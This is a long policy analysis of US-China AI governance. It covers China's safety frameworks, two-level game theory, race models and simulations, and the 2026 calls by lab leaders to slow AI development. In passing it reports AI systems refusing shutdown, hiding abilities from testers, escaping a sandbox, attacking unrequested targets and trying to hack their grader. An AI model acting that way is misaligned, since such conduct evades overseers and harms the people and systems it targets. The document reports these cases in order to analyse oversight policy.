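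Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for longer than most governments have. The first version of TC260's safety framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, accepted that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read that version as a sign that Chinese technical experts and policy advisers are increasingly concerned about loss of control and abuse of open models.

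The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and questions whether people will be able to predict and control the result. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 wants AI to stay under human control at all times and proposes research on common rules for catastrophic risks. It also admits that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer cannot fix every copy. But the framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the safety risks.

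Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in an interview carried by the news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is guidance rather than law, although regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company. This can give it considerable influence, because the regulator also decides who may launch a chatbot. But because the framework is not law, a regulator can ignore the parts that conflict with growth.

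| Measure | Date | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Services offered to the public in China: content, training data and filing |
| Labelling rules | In force 1 September 2025 | Providers and platforms must mark AI-generated content |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force 1 January 2026 | Raise fines for network operators; a new article commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring |
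| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Nobody directly; guidance for companies and regulators |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised in July and November 2026 | Nothing yet |

None of these sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop, and neither do the American state laws. The national legislature passed the amended Cybersecurity Law, which allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when a violation disables critical infrastructure. But the law's new article on AI mainly gives the government tasks and does not limit developers.

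A comprehensive law could change this, but it has been slow to come. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its yearly legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 and replaced it with vaguer wording in 2025. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised to speed up work on a basic law, as well as on safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. China still has no unified national AI law, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. A law on the whole life cycle could also reach models that a company develops but never offers to the public in China, which the Interim Measures exempt. The NDRC is an economic planning ministry and may be more inclined than the CAC to protect growth.

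The CAC is unlikely to give up its influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps a say through TC260's yearly updates while the new World AI Cooperation Organization represents China abroad.

### Political control and control over dangerous abilities

China's political control of AI is strict, compulsory and backed by punishment, while its control over dangerous abilities is recent and mostly voluntary. The 31 risks in the filing standard mainly concern what a model writes, such as subversive, discriminatory or defamatory text. A chatbot that avoided every forbidden subject could pass even if it was unusually good at hacking into power stations. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, or closed test environment, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The content rules would not have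 tested for this ability.

Officials could still adapt the filing system by adding tests for hacking or biological weapons. The system already gives the regulator a register of services, tests before launch and a way to remove a product, and most governments have none of these for AI. Officials would need evaluators who understand the new dangers, and they would have to extend the rule to models that a company uses only in-house. Extending the rule would be harder, because in-house use leaves no public trace.

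Companies have started to do some of this themselves. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31. She then describes a change within a few weeks:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
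- DeepSeek hired outside evaluators to test its V4 Pro system for the risk of losing control of it.
- Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

These steps carry more weight than statements of principle, because a company loses users when it weakens a model or withholds its weights. It is harder to establish why the companies took them. They may fear blame for an accident, want foreign customers, or be anticipating the promised law. Alibaba also has an ordinary commercial reason to charge for its best model. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, something Anthropic has suggested.

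### Two readings of Chinese restraint

On one reading, China could stop its developers faster than any democracy. The Ant and tutoring cases show that officials can act within days, against an entire industry and against its richest owner. They could also order the labs to slow down together without the antitrust suits that worry American lawyers. Thorbecke adds that the Party is obsessed with control, so it has little reason to allow autonomous machines that could threaten its grip on power. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and ministries find it hard to ignore a principle that the leader has stated in public.

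On the other reading, the party-state will not stop its AI companies because it sees AI as a source of national power. Its guidance puts innovation first, it pays for chips and data centres, and its cities compete to host labs. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. The day before, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security, but the obvious way to defend against such a model is to build one as good, which leads to the security dilemma that Herz and Jervis described.

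The first reading is mainly about the party-state's power over companies and the second about its will to use that power, so both can be true. The evidence for the power is strong where officials know what a company is doing, as they did with Ant's listing. They may not know what a lab is training on chips it rents in another country, or that a new model has begun to improve its own successors. An order to halt would then depend on managers reporting honestly, and managers who expect to lose money by reporting have a reason not to. Systems that punish bad news have long had this weakness, and authority over a company's founders does not remove it.

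The evidence is weaker on whether the party-state would use its authority to slow AI development for safety. Its statements about human control are weak evidence that it would, as long as they block no product, and its attacks on an American proposal are weak evidence that it wouldn't, because Chinese officials had no part in drafting the proposal. The government has accepted slower progress in order to replace Nvidia, so speed at the frontier is not its only aim. But it did so to build national strength, which doesn't show that it would also slow down for safety.

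Several observable decisions would separate the two readings:

- **The scope of the AI law.** A law that made developers test and report powerful models before using them in-house would be a real step towards restraint. One that covered only public services would leave the present gap open.
- **A refusal on safety grounds.** If regulators blocked or delayed a leading model because of its hacking ability or signs that it could escape control, and its political answers were acceptable, they would have used their power for this purpose for the first time in public.
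- **Treatment of open weights.** Open models serve China's drive for adoption, so a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous one would cost the state something it values.
- **Behaviour when chips are plentiful.** If Chinese labs got enough advanced chips and officials still limited the largest training runs, a shortage could no longer explain the slower pace.

The most informative of these would be a restriction that Chinese officials maintained while American labs kept advancing, because it would mean that they feared the technology more than falling behind. They have less reason to risk such a restriction while each new American model looks to them like a weapon, so a failure to act alone would not prove that they would refuse a limit that bound both countries.

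## How do bargains at home and bargains abroad constrain each other?

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would have to satisfy many people who took no part in the negotiations. Congress might refuse to pass a law binding American labs, or a Chinese ministry might let a favoured company carry on. In turn, a government that expects no deal abroad has less reason to restrain its companies at home.

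### Putnam's two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a national leader sits at one table with foreign governments and, at the same time, at another with legislators, agencies, interest groups and political advisers. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement abroad, and then the groups at home accept or reject it as it stands, because any change reopens the negotiations. Putnam calls this second step ratification, by which he means any approval or cooperation a deal needs to take effect, such as a Senate vote or a trade union's willingness to go along with spending cuts.

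A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that its domestic groups would accept. Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many inspections a year each will allow in its data centres. Congress will accept no fewer than 6, because it thinks fewer could miss cheating, and China's security agencies will accept no more than 10. Any number from 6 to 10 is then in both win-sets. The larger the two win-sets, the more likely they are to overlap. Putnam's example of win-sets that did not overlap is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements before the 1982 war.

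A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Congress insisted on at least 9 inspections, Beijing would have to choose between 9, 10 and no deal, and the Americans would get nearly all they wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling had already pointed out that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is hard to pressure. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is risky, because if Congress insisted on 11 inspections there would be no deal.

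Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it means to keep its promise but cannot get the deal accepted at home. For example, American negotiators promised in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Fear of involuntary defection can prevent a deal even between governments that trust each other's intentions. Outsiders also find it hard to tell the two apart, and a government that cheats has good reason to blame its legislature.

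Domestic politics can help a deal as well as block it. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. American officials sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil. West Germany and Japan acted more than six months before President Jimmy Carter did, so he could have broken his promise after they had kept theirs, but he kept it.

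### Who could stop a deal on AI?

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a formal US treaty. A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Congress would probably also have to pass a law to bind the labs. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes confronting Beijing as a rare point of agreement between the two parties, so a senator who votes for a deal with China risks attacks from both.

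Companies could sue to overturn the law, lobby to weaken it or keep officials ignorant of what their models can do. Investors could resist more quietly, by withholding the money a lab needs for computing if it slows down. Security agencies could object to foreign inspectors in data centres that also handle classified work. They could also tell senators that nobody can verify the deal, and few senators could contradict them.

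Authority over AI is also scattered across the American government. Asia Society names nine agencies and offices that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, but finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risk.

Beijing has a similar problem. Its army, internet regulator, economic planners, and ministries of industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security all have a stake. None of them could openly block a deal that Xi Jinping had endorsed, but they could interpret it narrowly or enforce it slowly. City governments that compete to host AI companies would have a reason to overlook violations, and the army could ask for an exemption that made the deal worthless to the Americans.

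The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concludes that the decisions with the most impact will be made within the two countries, not between them. It still thinks talks can make each country's systems safer and help each side learn what safety practices the other follows. Both uses need much smaller win-sets than a limit on development, since neither requires a new law or makes a company give up its place in the race.

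### What if the companies ask for restraint?

The labs would bear most of the cost of a slowdown and have the money to fight one. If they ask for it instead, as several of their leaders did in September 2026, the American win-set (the range of agreements that could win approval at home) should grow, because senators could no longer object that a limit would be forced on an unwilling industry. But the leading labs cannot speak for Nvidia or smaller developers, which also have influence.

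The labs' support could also weaken the American position abroad. If American companies want to slow down, a US negotiator cannot plausibly claim that they would never accept a slowdown, so Beijing could ask for more in return, such as looser chip controls. Loosening them would please Nvidia and alarm the members of Congress who voted for the controls.

Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the labs' motives. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Four months later, the company's chief executive called for a slower pace. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to slow down while keeping the lead, but the leader gains the most from freezing a race. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that talk of safety can become indistinguishable from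 a strategy of denying China key components. It gives more weight to a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build a global body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. Chinese supporters of restraint can defend an offer of membership at home more easily than a demand to stay second.

The Bonn summit suggests that the companies' support might matter most if people in each country can use the other's offer to argue for a deal at home. Chinese experts who worry about losing control of AI could cite an American offer, and American labs could cite a Chinese one. The Chinese experts probably have less influence in their government than Schmidt's allies had in his, though nobody outside Beijing can measure it.

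### Two governments with the power to fine

Suppose the two firms in the earlier example are in different countries, the prize of 100 goes to the winner's country, and each government can fine only its own firm. Each government can then decide how fast its own side goes, but the two governments face the same dilemma the firms did. If only one imposes the fine, its side expects 16 instead of the 32 it would expect if both raced, so neither imposes it.

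Domestic law works perfectly in this example, but the firms still race because their governments let them. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument on 8 September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a good reason for a government not to impose the fine alone, but it doesn't apply if both governments impose it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which fear of the foreign rival weakens rules at home and makes governments delay or dilute their commitments abroad.

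Involuntary defection makes a deal harder still. Suppose Beijing is willing to keep its promise but has to impose its fine before it knows whether Congress will pass the American one. Its side expects a payoff of 50 if the American fine passes and 16 if it fails. A race is worth 32, so the deal is better only if Beijing thinks the chance of passage is above about 47%. Washington would face the same calculation if it doubted that Chinese cities would enforce the fine.

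The result changes if one side has a lead. The table compares a government whose firm is level with a fast rival to one whose firm is ahead of that rival. The expected value is the chance of winning times the chance of avoiding disaster times the prize.

| Position and choice, against a fast rival | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, careful | 20% | 20% | 16 |
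| Level, fast | 50% | 36% | 32 |
| Ahead, careful | 75% | 20% | 60 |
| Ahead, fast | 90% | 36% | 57.6 |

The leading government now does better by restraining its firm even while its rival keeps racing. The numbers are illustrative, and the margin is thin. Racing too would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, so restraint is better only if a careful side keeps more than 80% of the chance of winning it would have had by racing. The leader keeps 83%, while a side level with its rival keeps only 40%. The leader would race if its chance of winning while careful were 70% instead of 75%, or if each racing side added a risk of disaster below about 17%.

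The result also depends on how bad a government thinks defeat and disaster would be. The example treats them as equally bad, since both leave a country with nothing. If the leader feared domination by the winner and so counted defeat as about 18 worse than that, it would race again. A government that counted the harm to its citizens from a disaster as more than 100, on top of the lost prize, would choose care even when level with its rival. Firms have little reason to count deaths among the public, but governments do, so the two could reasonably choose differently at the same odds. Much of the disagreement about whether the United States can safely slow down alone is about the size of these losses, which nobody has measured.

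### Models that join the two levels

Putnam called his two tables a metaphor and hoped that others would formalize it mathematically. Some formal work has followed, including *Involuntary defection in two-level games* (Iida, 1996), but models that combine competition between AI companies with bargaining between states are rare. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify what AI regulation would do, and notes that existing models mostly concern winner-takes-all arms races.

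Most recent models cover either firms or countries, but not both. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and only suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model firms, and find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) designs a voluntary scheme that pairs developers willing to cooperate, and leaves government programmes as an open problem. It describes a match between American and Chinese programmes as highly unlikely, because export controls and investment rules in both countries mean that joint research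 would need approval at several levels.

The closest thing to a joint model is Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which adds a foreign follower to his earlier model of American labs. The follower starts six months behind and keeps racing. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

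Gan first asks what rules the leading country's government should set at home. Without a foreign rival, the labs as a group would do best by using 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. At that share, a racing foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months. The labs need at least 0.85% to finish first, and 2.5% gives the best odds of avoiding a catastrophe in either country, if spending on safety research stays the same. The foreign rival therefore limits how much a sensible domestic rule can slow the labs, but the minimum speed is still far below full speed.

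The timing of a domestic rule matters as much as its strictness. A cap on the monthly risk from the leader's AI cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. A 12-month pause, during which the leader continues its safety research, cuts that chance from 80% to 29%. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the pause only cuts the chance from 99% to 94%.

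Gan then models a pause by both governments as a game. Each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, both governments return to the race. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than pausing if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 plus 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Neither government will accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race. A deal therefore has to include enough inspection to deter cheating without burdening either government more than it will accept, much as Putnam's deals have to fall inside two win-sets.

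Fewer deals are workable as the pause goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a country that starts cheating later catches up sooner, and inspectors have less time to detect the cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold until about month 19. Inspections at half the cost extend this to about month 32, while inspections at twice the cost rule out a deal from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts until about month 25, because the pause is then worth more to both. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any deal at the standard inspection cost.

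These dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more useful than the month. The model also leaves out the politics that Putnam described, because it treats each government as a single player with no Congress and gives the foreign follower no competing labs. Gan acknowledges that he does not solve the case where labs and governments choose at the same time, so no published result shows how a lab's lobbying would change a treaty, or how the prospect of a treaty would change a lab's spending.

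### Forty-three games

People have played out both levels together in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players formed four teams, two representing states, such as the United States and China, and two representing technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided up its AI research effort without knowing what the others were doing. Teams could keep their moves secret. A facilitator decided the outcomes, and a dice roll usually determined whether the most advanced AI was safe.

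The facilitators saw three kinds of race:

- **Companies against companies.** This happened especially when states gave companies broad freedom and ignored the risks. In the American team the choice often followed party lines and could reverse after an election. The Chinese team rarely left its companies alone.
- **Companies with states behind them.** States funded companies, bought from them or formed partnerships with them. This was the commonest kind and appeared in most games.
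- **States against states.** This happened in a large minority of games and often required a state to take over a company or bind it into a close partnership, because the companies were better at research.

When both states stayed out, the Western companies usually moved ahead but often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. When the states tried to negotiate, they often waited until the end of the game, and talks under time pressure usually failed. If they signed a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research.

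This is weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper, and they had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew something about AI, and many came from circles that worry about its risks. The rules also made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, which partly explains the finding that regulators fell behind. Players on the American side often quarrelled over autonomous weapons but settled in exchange for policy or resources, whereas the real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

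The claim that late deals fail is more believable, because Gan's model gives an independent reason for it. As catch-up times shrink, governments need more inspection and have less time to arrange it.

### Where Putnam's picture fits badly

Putnam's model ties each interest group to one government, but some companies have interests on both sides. Nvidia lobbies Washington to let it sell to China, and Manus had Chinese founders, a Singapore address and an American buyer. In Intelligence Rising, companies spent time persuading the other side's government as well as their own. China Focus reports that when governments pressed companies to depend less on China, 43% expanded elsewhere but kept their Chinese operations.

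Shared interests do not necessarily produce alliances across borders. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had AI models play 13 parties to the dispute over the 2022 American chip controls. Chipmakers and labs on both sides favoured adjusting the controls, while the simulated Chinese government was content to keep them as a reason for self-reliance. Yet none of the 77 coalitions that formed included both American and Chinese members. The players were language models with written profiles, so the result shows only how such models predict the parties would behave.

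Companies that can move also weaken any bargain between two governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms can relocate to avoid stricter rules. A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing might need the Gulf states to accept it too, so more win-sets would have to overlap.

Leaders can also go around their domestic groups, at least for a while. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a case discussed in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They could do this because the pledge cost companies nothing and needed no new law. A limit on AI training would impose costs on companies and require new law, so leaders would find it much harder to bypass domestic groups. Secrecy is not a reliable way to avoid domestic opposition either. Putnam notes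 that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their 1980s arms-for-hostages deal, which collapsed as soon as the public heard of it.

China is the hardest case for the theory. A committee of its legislature formally ratifies treaties but does not reject what the Party leadership has decided, so Xi cannot plausibly tell the Americans that his legislature would refuse. But Putnam did not think ratification had to be democratic. When Japan considered a naval treaty in 1930, its constitution was read as giving the armed forces a special say, and China's army or security ministry could have a similar influence without any vote.

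Outsiders cannot see the domestic limits on China's leaders as they can see those on an American president. Anyone can count likely Senate votes, but American negotiators would have to guess which deals the Chinese army would tolerate. They would also struggle to interpret a violation. If inspectors found a Chinese lab training a forbidden model, Xi might have ordered it, or a city government might have hidden it from him. Washington would have good reason to resume racing in the first case and to ask Beijing to punish the city in the second, but inspectors would find the same chips in the same building either way.

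## What happened when the leading developers asked to slow down together?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said publicly that AI development should slow down. AI executives usually explain their speed by pointing to competitors, so their agreement was a rough test of what else prevents a slowdown. The three did not agree on a pace, and an election campaign, a summit with China and Anthropic's share offering all affected what followed.

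### Why September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

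Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 170 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 lab employees who shared some of his worry had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, as the think tank IFP records.

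### Amodei's plan

By pacing, Amodei means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up, while labs continue to train models. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each lab gives a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other labs.
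2. Coordination among democracies. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes that difficult.
3. Coordination with authoritarian governments. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with countries such as China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

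The evaluators come first because the later steps depend on them. A promise to slow down means little if rivals cannot check whether a lab is keeping it. Outside evaluators with access to the lab's offices and computer systems would notice much more than those who only receive a finished model.

Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. He wrote that studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from their failures. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety work.

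He also ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty, as Huamani and Chan describe. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of development, or even pause it.

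Amodei argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is less reassuring for the country that is behind, because a common speed limit protects the leader's position. If both countries halved their speed, the follower would need twelve months to cross a gap it could have crossed in six. The limit is therefore easier to defend in Washington than in Beijing.

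### What the other chief executives promised

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk also repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

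Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development. He wrote on X that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Altman's endorsement promised a specific step that outsiders could check, while Musk's promised nothing. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, remarks that Musk gave up nothing with his three words. Neither reply named a rate of progress, a test that a model must pass or a date. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards in the week before the essay, so that delay cannot have been a response to Amodei.

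### The government's answer

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unspecified "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 14 September, according to Grech, he called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

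The House speaker, Mike Johnson, took a milder line. He wanted some safety measures and one big meeting with industry leaders, but said losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for immediate action to slow development and criticised Republican leaders for sending members home for the last part of September. Neither said what Congress should pass.

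David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, argued that the labs did not need the government. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest course was to "agree not to build it". He was right that any lab could slow down without permission, but one that did so alone might fall behind, and antitrust law makes an agreement among rivals risky.

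The officials' arguments are also hard to reconcile. Sacks invited the labs to slow down voluntarily, which he should not have done if a slower pace would let China win. If it would not, competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a rule. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. That could be true of some dangers, since a leading country has more say over how others use AI. But winning would not help much with the danger that worried Amodei most, because agents that escape an American lab's control are dangerous even if the United States is ahead.

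The administration had been willing to interrupt a lab's work when it saw a specific threat. In June, the Commerce Department's order had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 18 days. That order dealt with access to finished models, whereas a limit on training would have affected all the leading labs for much longer. Even so, the order is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot accept any delay.

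### Xi Jinping's visit

Xi Jinping came to Washington less than two weeks after Trump's remarks in Ireland. On 25 September, the White House said he and Trump had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

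Trade took up much of the rest of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the visit as historic. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two governments also promised to keep working on a pledge to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

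An incident channel could still ease the security dilemma a little. If AI agents from an American lab escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington might not convince them that it was an accident, but they would be much more suspicious if Washington said nothing.

But the channel does not restrain anyone. It does less than the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, since neither country agreed to give up any use of AI, forgo any test or slow down. Like the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, it was easy to agree on because it required nothing of companies and no new law. Amodei later applauded the channel. The pledge on military decisions that Trump and Xi made in November comes closer to a ban on dangerous uses.

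Beijing responded cautiously. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, and his government did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times had already attacked Amodei's proposal as a Cold War tactic. The Chinese government can favour human control of AI and still distrust an American company's plan for achieving it.

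Amodei gave Beijing some reason for distrust. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. In November, Amodei again asked the United States to seek agreement with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". To a Chinese official, that combination would look like a request that China stop catching up.

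### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted the AI companies' leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump signed an executive order the same day telling the federal government to use the new term.

Trump signed the accord alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The signed page carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

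- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its skills in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

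The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force of its own. No agency enforces it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It might gain some force indirectly, because a company that advertises its compliance and then violates the accord could face a claim that it deceived the public. Eight state attorneys general brought claims of roughly that kind against OpenAI two weeks later.

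The outside audits are also a weaker check than the evaluators Amodei proposed. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A lab with modest controls could therefore pass if they worked. The companies did not promise auditors the same access as employees. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned two weeks earlier, in Huamani and Chan's report, that auditors would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public. She added that regulation would be weak without scientifically valid ways to test models.

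In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) is more favourable. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. His assessment seems fair for the ordinary failures that competition and reputation already discourage. But the accord would offer little protection if AI improved itself faster than anyone could control it, because the accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

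The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

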